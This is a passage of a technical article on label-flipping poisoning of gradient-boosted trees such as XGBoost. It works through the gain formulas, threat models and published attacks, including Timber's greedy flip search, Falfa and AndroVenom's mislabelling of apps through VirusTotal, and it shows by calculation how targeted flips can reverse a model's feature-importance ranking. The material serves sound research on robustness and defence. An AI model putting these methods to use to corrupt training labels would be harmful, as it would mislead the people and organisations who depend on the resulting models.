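# Flipped training labels in gradient-boosted decision trees: effects on accuracy and feature importance, and how the defences compare

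## How boosted trees learn from labels and how feature importance is computed

Gradient-boosted decision trees are machine-learning models for tabular data, which has one row per example and one column per feature. A bank might train one on past loans, with income, age and existing debt as features and whether the borrower defaulted as the label. The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, which the training algorithm builds one after another. The open-source library XGBoost (Chen and Guestrin, 2016, *XGBoost*) is among the most widely used implementations. Of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015, 17 used it. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues, 2024) still calls boosted trees the leading algorithm for tabular data.

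Label flipping changes the recorded class of training examples but not their features. Flips may be random or follow a pattern. The flip rate, η, is the share of training labels that are wrong. When an attacker flips the labels, η is also the attacker's budget. (XGBoost's eta parameter is the learning rate, described below, and is unrelated to flipping.)

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether income is below 30,000. Each test, or split, divides the examples that reach it into two groups. The groups that the tree divides no further are its leaves. In XGBoost, every leaf holds a number, which the tree assigns to each example that reaches that leaf.

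The example's score, s, is the sum of these numbers over all the trees. For a two-class problem, the score is the log-odds of the positive class, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it to a probability. A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2.2 means about 0.9.

Boosting builds trees in sequence. The algorithm starts from a constant prediction, measures how far that prediction is from each label, and fits a small tree to the errors. It adds the tree to the model, fits the next tree to the errors that remain, and repeats this for tens or thousands of rounds. Before adding each tree, it multiplies the leaf values by a learning rate below 1 so that no single tree corrects the whole error.

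XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* describes random forests and boosted trees as "really the same models", trained differently. A forest grows each tree independently, on its own random sample of the rows and with a random choice of features at each split, then averages the trees' predictions or takes a vote. A wrong label can therefore mislead only the trees whose sample contains it. In boosting, a wrong label alters the first tree, which alters the errors that the second tree fits. The label also remains in the training data, producing an error for each later tree to reduce. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) call this dependence of each tree on earlier ones "sequential residual dependency", and they think it partly causes unstable feature rankings even when the labels are correct.

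### From a label to a leaf value

For two classes XGBoost normally minimises the log-loss. With y = 1 for a positive label and y = 0 for a negative one, the loss on a single example is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The algorithm does not work with this expression directly. At each round it replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation around the current score, which needs two numbers per example. The gradient g is the first derivative of the loss with respect to the score, and the Hessian h is the second derivative:

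g = p − y

h = p(1 − p)

The test code for XGBoost's R package, *test custom objective*, contains the same two expressions. The gradient g is the prediction error. If the model gives an example a probability of 0.9, then g is −0.1 when the recorded label is positive and +0.9 when it is negative. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves at the current prediction. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9.

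The label y appears in g but not in h, so within a boosting round a label directly affects the new tree only through the gradient. Labels affect the Hessian indirectly, because p comes from trees fitted using earlier gradients. Labels can also affect the model before the first round, because XGBoost estimates the starting prediction from the training data for selected objectives, unless the user sets it.

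Now take a leaf and let G be the sum of the gradients of the examples in it, and H the sum of their Hessians. If the leaf's value is w, its contribution to the approximate training objective is

Gw + ½(H + λ)w² + γ.

Here λ is a penalty on large leaf values, and γ is a fixed charge for each leaf. This is a parabola in w, and its lowest point lies at

w = −G/(H + λ).

A leaf in which positive labels outweigh the current predictions has a negative G and receives a positive value, which raises the score of every example that lands there. The quadratic objective can also be read as a squared error weighted by h, with a target of −g/h for each example. Chen and Guestrin use this reading when they choose candidate split points. With λ = 0, the leaf value is the weighted average of the targets. One label therefore shifts the average by a limited amount in a leaf with many examples, but can shift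 it a lot in a leaf with few examples or little total Hessian.

Putting the best w back into the objective gives −½G²/(H + λ) + γ for the leaf. A split replaces one leaf by two, and its gain is the resulting fall in the objective:

Gain = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

The subscripts L and R stand for the left and right groups. The first two terms are the scores of the new leaves, the third is the score of the undivided leaf, and γ is a penalty for the extra leaf. Each G is summed before it is squared, so positive and negative gradients in the same group cancel, and a split that separates them scores higher.

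To find the best split, the exact version of the algorithm sorts the examples by one feature, then moves along the list, keeping running totals of g and h and computing the gain at every possible boundary. It repeats this for every feature. The default version groups the values of each continuous feature into at most 256 bins and considers only the boundaries between bins. Both versions are greedy, meaning they take the best split available at each step without checking whether a worse one would allow a better split further down the tree.

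The parameter documentation for XGBoost 3.3.0, released on 21 July 2026, gives defaults of 1 for λ, 0 for γ, 0.3 for the learning rate and 6 for the maximum tree depth. Another setting, min_child_weight, defaults to 1 and rejects any split that would leave a group with a Hessian sum below that value. At a prediction of 0.5, each example contributes 0.25 to the sum, so four examples are enough to meet the default minimum.

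### A split worked by hand

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, half of them positive, the starting prediction is 0.5, and λ and γ are 0. Each positive example then has g = −0.5, each negative one has g = +0.5, and all have h = 0.25. Over the whole set, G = 0 and H = 250, so the third term in the gain formula is 0.

Feature A divides the examples into two halves, one 90% positive and the other 10% positive. The first half has 450 positives and 50 negatives:

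G = 450 × (−0.5) + 50 × 0.5 = −200

H = 500 × 0.25 = 125

The other half has G = +200 and the same H. The gain is ½(40,000/125 + 40,000/125) = 320, and the two leaf values are +1.6 and −1.6.

Feature B also divides the examples into halves, but these are 70% and 30% positive. The gradient sums are −100 and +100, the gain is ½(10,000/125 + 10,000/125) = 80, and the leaf values would be +0.8 and −0.8. B's halves differ from an even mix by 20 percentage points and A's by 40. The gain grows with the square of this difference, so A's gain is four times B's and the algorithm picks A. With λ at its default of 1, the gains would be 317 for A and 79 for B, which is little different because the groups are large.

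XGBoost should report figures twice as large as these. Chen and Guestrin's pseudocode scores splits without the factor ½, and in a 2015 forum answer, *how is xgboost quality calculated*, dataShrimp used a formula without it to reproduce a score that XGBoost had printed. This is weak evidence for current versions, but the factor is the same for every split, so it doesn't change the order of the features.

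Suppose each tree has a single split, the learning rate is 0.3, and features A and B are independent of each other within each class. The first tree moves the scores to +0.48 and −0.48, or probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. These are still far from the true 90% and 10%, so much of A's signal remains in the errors. In the second round, a split on A would gain 169 and a split on B would gain 56, so the algorithm picks A again. It also picks A in the third and fourth rounds. In the fifth round, B has the larger gain, 34 to A's 33. The ranking of features therefore builds up over many rounds, and in some of them the gains are very close.

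### Measures of feature importance

A feature-importance score condenses this history, or the behaviour of the finished model, into one number per feature. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists five scores that come from the trees themselves:

- `total_gain` adds up the gain of every split on the feature.
- `gain` is the average gain per split on the feature.
- `weight` is the split count, the number of times the trees use the feature.
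- `cover` is the average coverage of those splits, where the coverage of a split is the Hessian sum of the training examples that reach it.
- `total_cover` adds up the same coverage.

The defaults, like the names, are easy to confuse. XGBoost's `get_score` function returns the split count by default, whereas its scikit-learn-style interface returns average gain, as MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python* points out. Two analysts can therefore get different importance tables from the same model. Neither default is total gain. `get_score` also omits any feature that no tree uses, rather than listing it with a score of zero.

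Permutation importance is computed from a trained model's predictions rather than its internal structure. The analyst measures the model's accuracy on an evaluation set, shuffles one feature's values among the rows, and measures the accuracy again. Shuffling preserves the feature's overall distribution but breaks its connection with the label and the other features. The feature's importance is the loss of accuracy, usually averaged over several shuffles. Scikit-learn's general-purpose function for computing it accepts XGBoost models.

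SHAP values start from a single prediction. They adapt the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among the players. Imagine revealing the features of one example one at a time, and after each step noting how far the model's expected score has moved. The movement depends on the order in which the features come, so the Shapley calculation averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. For one example the SHAP values of all features, plus a constant term, add up exactly to the score s before its conversion into a probability. An algorithm called TreeSHAP makes the calculation fast for trees, and version 3.3.0 of XGBoost brought a quicker and numerically more stable variant of it. To rank features over a whole dataset, analysts drop the signs and take the mean. In the notation of Caraker and colleagues, the importance of feature j over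 N′ reference rows is

I_j = (1/N′) Σ_i |φ_j(i)|,

where φ_j(i) is the SHAP value of feature j for row i.

The five-tree model from the worked example, with four splits on A and one on B, is small enough to score by hand. The table assumes that the evaluation set has the same proportions as the training set.

| Measure | Labels that enter the score | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | Training labels, directly through the gradients | 642 | 34 |
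| Average gain | Training labels, directly through the gradients | 161 | 34 |
| Split count | Training labels, through the choice of splits | 4 | 1 |
| Average cover | Training labels, through the choice of splits and earlier predictions | 220 | 162 |
| Permutation importance | Evaluation labels | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | None after training | 1.36 | 0.19 |

All of the measures rank A first, but they differ widely on how far ahead of B it is. A is 19 times as important as B by total gain, seven times by SHAP value, and four times by split count. B's permutation importance is zero because the single tree that splits on B moves the scores by only 0.19, which is never enough to move a prediction across the 0.5 threshold. Shuffling B therefore leaves accuracy at 90%, while shuffling A lowers it to 50%. A claim that flipped labels "halved the importance" of a feature means little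 unless we know which measure the author used.

The second column matters just as much when labels are corrupted. Flipped training labels can affect every measure in the table because they change the model itself. The scores taken from the trees are fixed once training ends, so checking the labels later does not change them. Permutation importance uses labels again after training, so flips in the evaluation set can distort it even when the model is sound. If it is computed on the training rows, the same wrong labels affect both the model and the importance calculation. SHAP values need only the features of the reference rows, so flipped evaluation labels do not affect them. However, if flipped training labels have led the model to rely on the wrong feature, a correct SHAP calculation will give that feature a large share of the credit because the model now uses it to make predictions.

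## Who can corrupt the labels and which labels they flip

Two training sets with 10% of their labels wrong can produce very different models, depending on which labels are wrong. Clerical errors scattered over the whole table may do little harm, while the same number concentrated on one kind of customer can teach the model the wrong answer for those customers. To plan a test or judge a defence, the tester therefore needs to know who could have caused the errors and how they would have chosen which labels to flip, as well as the flip rate.

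### Writing down a threat model

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they could do and what they want. Suppose the bank from the earlier loan example relies on an outside collection agency to report whether some of its borrowers defaulted. Before testing anything, the bank might write:

- Source: the agency supplies the labels for 30% of the training loans. It supplies none of the labels in the evaluation set, which bank staff have checked.
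- Knowledge: the agency knows the features and true outcomes of its own loans, but not the bank's other data or its XGBoost settings.
- Budget: the bank audits the agency's reports and would notice if more than one in ten were wrong, so the agency can flip at most 3% of all training labels.
- Goal: the agency wants the model to approve more borrowers of the kind it handles.

An attacker who labels both the training set and the evaluation set can hide the damage, because the model would learn the wrong answers and then score well against them. A clean holdout, which is an evaluation set with checked labels that no attacker could alter, prevents this.

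*New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* (Ramirez, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) lists what an attacker may know: the features, the type of model, the learning algorithm, its settings and the training data. A white-box attacker knows all of these and any defence. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model but may be able to query it. Grey-box attackers are in between, and typically know the model and the data but not the defence. Full knowledge is rare in practice. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) calls it an unrealistic assumption but uses it because it gives a worst case for applications that need assurance.

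The bank's budget of 3% comes from multiplying the 30% of labels that the agency can reach by the 10% of those that it dares to change. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) make the same distinction in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*. They found that, for the same product, reaching more labels and flipping a smaller share of them could do more damage than reaching fewer and flipping a larger share. This is probably because wider access gives the attacker more examples to choose from. Their experiments used image classifiers, so the result may not hold for boosted trees, but it is a good reason to record both numbers.

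An attacker may want to lower accuracy on all kinds of cases, which a clean holdout should reveal. Failure on chosen cases is harder to detect, because overall accuracy can stay almost the same while the model gets one customer, product or app wrong. A backdoor, which makes the model fail whenever a trigger pattern is present, is a special case of this, and label flips alone can create one. An attacker might also want to make the model's explanation misleading. For example, an insider could relabel defaults among the buyers of one loan product so that the product looks unimportant in the bank's feature ranking. This goal is plausible, but none of the attacks described below was designed to do this.

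### Three patterns of wrong labels

A transition matrix gives, for each true class, the probability of each recorded class. With two classes it needs only two numbers, a and b:

| | Recorded negative | Recorded positive |
|---|---|---|
| True negative | 1 − a | a |
| True positive | b | 1 − b |

If a share π of the examples is truly positive, the overall flip rate is η = (1 − π)a + πb.

In symmetric noise, a and b are equal and do not depend on the features. A clerk who occasionally presses the wrong key produces roughly this kind of noise. In class-dependent noise, a and b differ. For example, if the bank's system records a loan as repaid unless someone reports a default, lost reports turn defaults into repayments, but nothing turns repayments into defaults. With three or more classes, class-dependent noise includes pair noise, in which each class is confused with one particular other class.

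Feature-dependent noise can't be described by a single matrix, because a and b vary with the features of the example. Recent loans are a common cause, since the bank records borrowers who haven't defaulted yet as good customers, and some of them will default later. The chance of an error depends on the age of the loan, which may be a feature. Most systematic errors and most deliberate attacks are of this type.

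All three patterns can have the same flip rate. Suppose half of all borrowers truly default, recent loans make up a quarter of the data, and η is 10% in every case. The table shows how each pattern affects a group of loans, 60% of which truly default.

| Noise | a | b | Recorded default rate in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.10 | 0.10 | 58% |
| Class-dependent | 0 | 0.20 | 48% |
| Feature-dependent, recent loans | 0 | 0.80 | 12% |
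| Feature-dependent, older loans | 0 | 0 | 60% |

A model that matched the recorded rates exactly would still predict default for this group under symmetric noise. It would narrowly predict repayment under class-dependent noise, and confidently predict repayment for recent loans under feature-dependent noise. Symmetric noise with η below 50% pulls every group towards an even split but can't reverse the majority, whereas the other two patterns can. These calculations are about the labels alone, and a real model trained on a finite sample can predict the wrong class under symmetric noise too.

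### How wrong labels enter the data

Labels are most exposed where people outside the training team decide them. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) describe an attacker who rates products falsely to mislead a recommender system, and another who sets up a mailbox and reports spam as legitimate mail. Paid annotators and employees with access to the database could also corrupt labels. The victim may notice nothing odd about the rows, because flipping adds no strange-looking artefacts to the data (*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, 2020).

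Attackers can also corrupt automated labelling. Researchers and security companies often label an Android app as malicious if enough of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, flag it. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) presents AndroVenom, a method that makes antivirus engines flag harmless apps. The apps still work normally, and the features that common malware detectors extract from them don't change. A model trained on the resulting data therefore receives ordinary harmless examples with the wrong label. VirusTotal flagged all 160 altered apps that the researchers uploaded, with an average of 13 of its 62 engines flagging each one. To avoid contaminating public data any further, the researchers simulated the rest of the attack on their own collection of about 40,000 apps.

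The paper's two headline figures, 1% and 0.015%, refer to different attacks. In the first, Lan and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen harmless apps as malicious, from 1% to 20% of the training set, and measured how much malware the detectors still caught. Relabelling 1% seriously damaged some models, but not boosted trees. With the alarm threshold set so that 0.1% of harmless apps triggered it, the boosted trees' detection rate fell from 85.2% to 83.9%, a smaller change than the usual variation between repeated runs. The neural network's rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%. With 20% relabelled, the boosted trees still caught 71.8% of malware, while the neural network caught 7.9%.

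This result is surprising because boosting has a reputation for handling mislabelled data poorly. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) starts from the expectation that boosting models will generally be susceptible. Lan and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds of error correction help the boosted trees, but did not test this. The wrong labels were also random within the harmless class, which is far from the worst case.

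The 0.015% figure comes from an attack on a single app, TikTok. Lan and colleagues added five slightly altered copies of it to the training data, all labelled malicious. This adds mislabelled rows rather than flipping existing labels, but the wrong labels have the same effect. When the threshold allowed 1% of harmless apps to trigger an alarm, five copies were enough to make the boosted trees classify the real TikTok as malware every time. At the stricter threshold of 0.1%, five copies never succeeded, 50 succeeded half the time and 500 succeeded every time. The overall detection rate barely moved at the looser threshold and varied by a few percentage points at the stricter one. Testing on a holdout of several thousand apps could easily miss such an attack, because it changes the classification of only one app.

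### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker can flip labels at random without knowing anything about the model, and this is the usual baseline. It is weak compared with choosing which labels to flip. In *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023) trained neural networks on ten tabular datasets and flipped 10% of the labels. Random flips lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average, whereas flips chosen by their algorithm, Falfa, lowered it by 2.3 to 11.6 points, with an average of 7.6.

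Other methods need the training data but not the model. Calzavara and colleagues tested two that choose which labels to flip in a single pass. One gives each example a score based on entropy, a measure of how mixed or uncertain a set of labels is, and uses the scores to choose the flips. The other uses K-Medoids clustering to divide the examples into two groups around typical members, then chooses the flips using distances. Both finish within seconds, but neither checks whether the flips harm the model.

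An attacker with full knowledge could in principle try every possible set of flips and keep the most damaging one. This is infeasible even for small datasets, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 1,000. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* uses a greedy search instead. The attacker flips one label, retrains the model, records the error and restores the label. After doing this for every example, the attacker permanently flips the label that caused the most error, then starts again with the altered data. Greedy search can miss the most damaging set, because two flips that are harmless separately may be damaging together. It is also slow, since making 500 flips in a dataset of 5,000 examples requires training up to 2.5 million models.

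Timber, the attack that Calzavara and colleagues designed for decision trees, speeds up this search. A single flip rarely changes the whole tree. The split at the top depends on all of the examples, so one label is unlikely to alter it, while splits further down depend on fewer examples and change more easily. Timber uses this in four steps:

1. Train a tree on the current labels. At each split, calculate how the information gain (the fall in entropy that these trees use in place of XGBoost's gain) would change after a flip. Only four cases are possible, because the example is either positive or negative and falls either left or right.
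2. Make the same calculation for every rival split. If no rival would overtake the chosen split after an example's label is flipped, the example is stable at that point in the tree.
3. To test a flip, follow the example down from the top to the first split where it is not stable, and retrain only the part of the tree from there down.
4. After testing all the examples, flip the most damaging label and repeat until the budget runs out.

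In the paper's illustration, a tree has 1,000 training examples and the candidate flip first affects a split that 400 of them reach. Timber retrains only that part of the tree. This makes it faster than the full greedy search, but it chooses the same flips and so does no more damage. A quicker variant, TES, starts with the examples that need the least retraining and accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy at all.

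For a random forest, Timber annotates each tree separately and measures the damage to the forest as a whole. On Musk2, which has 6,598 examples, the full greedy search had not finished after ten hours, while Timber took 1 hour 41 minutes and TES 29 minutes. On the Breast Cancer dataset, which has 569 examples, Timber was slower than the full greedy search because its extra bookkeeping took more time than it saved.

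### What Timber did to random forests

Calzavara and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of the training data, the algorithm and its settings. They flipped between 1% and 10% of the training labels, all in the positive class, and regarded 10% as the upper limit for a realistic attack. The forests had at most 15 trees and no bootstrap sampling, so every tree used all of the training rows.

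The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of actual positives that the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. It runs from 0 to 1. The table gives test-set results with 10% of the training labels flipped and no defence.

| Dataset | F1, clean labels | F1 after Timber | F1 after TES | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy after Timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
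| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

The two defences that Calzavara and colleagues tried recovered only part of these losses on most of the datasets.

The budget partly explains why the Musk2 result looks the most dramatic. Only 15% of the examples belong to the smaller class. If that is the positive class, flipping 10% of all labels means flipping two-thirds of the positives. A model trained on those labels would probably miss many positives, whichever ones the attacker chose. The much simpler entropy method lowered the F1 score to 0.49, a drop about four-fifths as large as Timber's. Accuracy fell by only 8 points, to 0.88, but always predicting the larger class would give about 0.85.

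It is hard to say how much of the damage came from clever selection, because Calzavara and colleagues left the random-flip results out of the paper, saying only that random flips performed poorly. A transition matrix doesn't show this either, because its values of a and b are the same for Timber as for an attacker who flips the same number of positives at random, even if one does much more harm. A tester who simulates class-dependent noise with the correct rates may therefore still underestimate a deliberate attack.

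### Why boosted trees need a different attack

Calzavara and colleagues leave extending Timber to boosting for future work and describe it as challenging. Timber saves time because most of a forest stays the same after a flip, whereas each boosted tree depends on the ones before it. *ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on proving that an XGBoost model was trained correctly, gives the same dependence as a reason why certifying XGBoost training is much harder than certifying a single tree.

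In the worked example from the previous section, flipping one of the 450 positives in feature A's first group changes the gradient sum from −200 to −199 and the leaf value from 1.6 to 1.592. The first tree keeps the same split, but all 500 examples in the leaf now have slightly different scores, and so slightly different gradients and Hessians when the second tree is built. Any list of stable examples for the second tree is therefore out of date.

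This makes an efficient attack harder to design, but it does not protect the model. An attacker can still run the plain greedy search and retrain the whole boosted model for every candidate flip. With 5,000 examples, 500 flips and one second to train each model, this would take about 29 days on a single machine. Fewer examples, fewer flips or more machines would shorten this.

Gradient-informed attacks avoid this trial and error, but they need a differentiable model, one whose parameters can change smoothly. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack flips the labels that would push the next training update furthest from the direction that honest labels would give. They derived the rule for logistic regression and also tested it on neural networks. XGBoost's own gradients don't help the attacker, because they describe how the loss changes with an example's score, not with the splits. Splits don't change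 smoothly, because a small change in the data either leaves a split where it is or replaces it with another one. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) gives the same reason for not using gradient-based methods on random forests and XGBoost, although it deals with attacks on the inputs of a finished model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker can also choose new flips in every training round, whereas a bank's table of labels normally stays fixed during training.

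Falfa may get around the problem. It compares the probabilities from a model trained on clean labels with those from a model trained on flipped ones, uses the difference to choose a better set of flips, and retrains. Chang and colleagues say it works with any classifier that uses cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the same as XGBoost's log-loss. Nothing in the method seems to rule out boosted trees, but Chang and colleagues tested it only on neural networks.

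A short search of the literature up to October 2026 found no attack that selects label flips for boosted trees, though one may exist. The closest match, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), adapts an attack to XGBoost using mislabelled training points, but the attacker is the model's trainer, who wants to pass an accuracy audit. The worst case for boosted trees when an outsider can change only the labels is still unmeasured. Timber's results show how badly a small forest can fail under a well-informed attacker, but they cannot be used to estimate the damage to an XGBoost model with hundreds of trees.

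## How flipped labels change splits, leaf values and importances

Nobody has measured the worst case for boosted trees, but the formulas for gain and leaf value show how a given set of flips changes the first few trees. Except for measurements from named studies, the numbers in this section are calculations, not XGBoost output. The calculations use the same 1,000 examples as before, half of them positive, with a starting prediction of 0.5 and λ and γ set to 0. Feature A splits the examples into halves that are 90% and 10% positive, and feature B splits them into halves that are 70% and 30% positive.

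### Random flips shrink all the gains together

At a prediction of 0.5, flipping a label reverses the sign of the gradient and leaves the Hessian at 0.25. Under symmetric noise each label flips with probability η, so an example's expected gradient becomes

(1 − η)g + η(−g) = (1 − 2η)g.

On average, every gradient sum and leaf value is multiplied by 1 − 2η. The gain formula squares the sums, so the part of each gain that reflects a real pattern is multiplied by (1 − 2η)². At η = 20% this is 0.36, so A's gain falls from 320 to 115.2 and B's from 80 to 28.8, and A's gain is still four times B's. A's leaf values fall from ±1.6 to ±0.96.

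Chance adds a little to these figures because the flips don't fall evenly on the two sides of a split. The imbalance raises the average gain of any fixed split by 2η(1 − η), or 0.32 at 20% noise. This increase doesn't depend on the number of examples, whereas the gain from real signal grows in proportion to it, so the increase is negligible with 1,000 examples.

*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2016) proves the same (1 − 2η)² rule for ordinary decision trees that choose splits by Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a node with a share p of positives. The proof carries over to XGBoost's first tree because, with these settings, the gain is the fall in Gini impurity multiplied by the number of examples. For A, impurity falls from 0.50 to 0.18, so the gain is 1,000 × 0.32 = 320. The rule doesn't hold for every way of choosing splits.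 In one case the paper constructs, 40% symmetric noise reverses the order of two splits scored by entropy, although the order held in most of its simulations.

They left class-dependent noise for future work, but similar algebra covers the first tree. In terms of the transition matrix's a and b, a group with a true positive share p has a recorded share of a + (1 − a − b)p. Differences between groups are therefore multiplied by 1 − a − b, and gains by its square. Gains also depend on the starting prediction, which XGBoost has estimated from the training labels since version 2.0.0, according to XGBoost's *Intercept*. With λ = 0, this rescales every first-round gain equally, so their order doesn't change. The predictions may still change. The bank's lost default reports made a group of mostly defaulters look like mostly repayers in the records, so a model could rank features correctly and still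 approve the wrong loans.

The (1 − 2η)² factor has limits even under symmetric noise. A positive γ is subtracted from each split's gain and doesn't shrink as noise reduces the gains. With γ = 10, a split with a gain of 20 before the subtraction is kept on clean labels but not at 20% noise, where that gain falls to 7.2. From the second round on, predictions have moved away from 0.5, so a flip changes the gradient's size as well as its sign. In the worked example with a learning rate of 0.3, A's second-round gain falls from 169 to 58, a factor of 0.34 rather than 0.36.

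### Flips that follow the features can reverse the ranking

Systematic errors can strengthen one feature while weakening another. Each feature's "high" half has more positives than its "low" half. A and B are independent within each class, which determines how many examples fall into each combination of their halves. A and B disagree on 340 examples, and A matches the correct label on 270 of these: 135 positives with A high and B low, and 135 negatives with A low and B high. Flipping the labels in these two groups makes them match B instead of A.

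The table gives the number of positives and negatives in each group, with the first-round gains underneath. The targeted columns show the effect of flipping the labels of 50 or 100 examples of each class, which is 10% or 20% of all labels. The symmetric column contains expected counts.

| Group | Clean | 20% symmetric | 10% targeted | 20% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high, B high | 315 / 15 | 255 / 75 | 315 / 15 | 315 / 15 |
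| A high, B low | 135 / 35 | 115 / 55 | 85 / 85 | 35 / 135 |
| A low, B high | 35 / 135 | 55 / 115 | 85 / 85 | 135 / 35 |
| A low, B low | 15 / 315 | 75 / 255 | 15 / 315 | 15 / 315 |
| Gain of A | 320 | 115.2 | 180 | 80 |
| Gain of B | 80 | 28.8 | 180 | 320 |

If k examples of each class flip, A's gain is (200 − k)²/125 and B's is (100 + k)²/125. The gains are equal at k = 50, and one more flip in each class makes B's larger. The 20% targeted flips change a fifth of the positives and a fifth of the negatives, so their transition matrix is the same as that of 20% symmetric noise. Someone who knew only the matrix would expect A to still have the larger gain.

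An honest labeller who tends to go by B when the evidence is mixed would produce the same pattern without any attack.

At 20%, the targeted column is the clean column with A and B swapped. The same swap occurs in every later tree, because the algorithm has no other information about the two features. The next table shows how both kinds of noise affect the five-tree model, in which each tree has a single split.

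| Measure | Clean: A, B | 20% symmetric: A, B | 20% targeted: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 642, 34 | 219, 9 | 34, 642 |
| Split count | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1.36, 0.19 | 0.76, 0.09 | 0.19, 1.36 |
| Accuracy on a clean holdout | 90% | 90% | 70% |

Symmetric noise cuts total gain by about two-thirds but does not change the split count or the accuracy, so a fall in total gain does not prove that predictions have become worse. The targeted flips reduce accuracy to 70% because the model's predictions now follow B. If the evaluation labels contained the same errors, the model would appear to be 90% accurate.

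This reversal depends on features A and B disagreeing often enough. If they nearly always agreed, few examples would distinguish them. A real table also has more than two features, and flips aimed at one pair would change the gains of any others correlated with them.

### Small nodes lose the real pattern first

At XGBoost's default depth of 6, a tree can have 64 leaves, so 1,000 examples would average about 16 per leaf. Most splits near the bottom are based on a few dozen examples at most, so chance affects them much more than splits higher up.

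If A divides a node of 20 examples, half of them positive, in the same proportions as before, the clean gain is 6.4. At 30% symmetric noise, the real part of the gain falls to 6.4 × 0.16, or about 1.0. Uneven flips add 0.42 on average, which brings the total to about 1.4.

Now suppose that A competes with an irrelevant continuous feature, such as an account number, that has a different value for each of the 20 examples. The default `min_child_weight` here requires at least four examples on each side of the split, which leaves 13 possible boundaries. Across all 184,756 ways to arrange ten positives and ten negatives along the feature, the best boundary has a gain of at least 1.0 in 57% of arrangements and at least 1.4 in 42%. With five such features, the chance that at least one reaches 1.4 is 93%. On clean labels, by contrast, A has a gain of 6.4, which a single irrelevant feature matches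 in fewer than 0.3% of arrangements.

These figures assume that the recorded labels in the node are still balanced and that λ is 0. The default λ of 1 lowers every gain in a node this small, and it lowers the gains of very uneven splits most. A's clean gain, for example, falls from 6.4 to 4.6.

The gain a feature achieves by luck depends as much on its number of possible boundaries as on the noise. A binary feature offers only one split, and when it is irrelevant its average gain by luck is about 0.5, regardless of node size. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just Add Noise*, proved that for a continuous feature the best gain by luck keeps growing with the number of examples, though very slowly. If none of the features is informative, the first split of an ordinary decision tree will almost certainly use a continuous feature once the training set is large enough. They also proved that the winning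 split tends to cut off a small fraction of the examples at one end.

Ghosh and colleagues calculated how many examples a leaf needs before its majority label is safe from symmetric noise. The number is

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / [ρ²(1 − 2η)²],

where ρ is the clean difference between the shares of positives and negatives, and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong majority. In XGBoost's first tree the majority decides the sign of the leaf value, so the formula applies there too. For a leaf that is 90% positive, with δ at 5%, it requires 15 examples at 10% noise, 59 at 30% and 235 at 40%. Ghosh and colleagues describe the bound as loose, so fewer may be enough in practice.

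Their experiments on single decision trees roughly match the formula. On artificial data in a two-by-two checkerboard pattern, trees with very small leaves lost accuracy under noise even with 20,000 training examples, but a minimum of 50 examples per leaf was enough to avoid this at 30% noise. In another test, a tree reached 95% accuracy with 400 examples at 20% noise but needed 4,000 at 40%, close to the ninefold increase the formula predicts. Boosting spreads its predictions over many trees, so these thresholds may not apply to XGBoost.

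### Later trees chase the flipped examples

As boosting continues, splits on the real features eventually stop reducing the training loss. For example, at 20% symmetric noise, 100 examples with A high might have 74 positive labels and 26 negative ones. If A is the only useful feature, the model comes to predict 0.74 for all of them. Each example labelled positive then has a gradient of −0.26, and each one labelled negative has a gradient of +0.74. These gradients sum to zero, so another split on A gains nothing.

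The individual errors remain, and they are largest for labels that contradict a confident prediction. When the model predicts 0.99, a positive example flipped to negative has a gradient of 0.99, while a correctly labelled one beside it has a gradient of −0.01. Eisenbürger and colleagues also measured larger gradients for flipped examples than for clean ones. Only separating flipped examples from clean ones can reduce the loss further, so new trees split off regions where flipped examples happen to lie together.

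If the six examples with the highest values of an irrelevant feature C include five recorded negatives, a split that separates these six from the rest has a gain of 5.5 and gives them a leaf value of −3.0. With a learning rate of 0.3, this leaf lowers the prediction for all six, including the one recorded positive, from 0.74 to 0.54. It will also lower the prediction for any future case with an equally high value of C.

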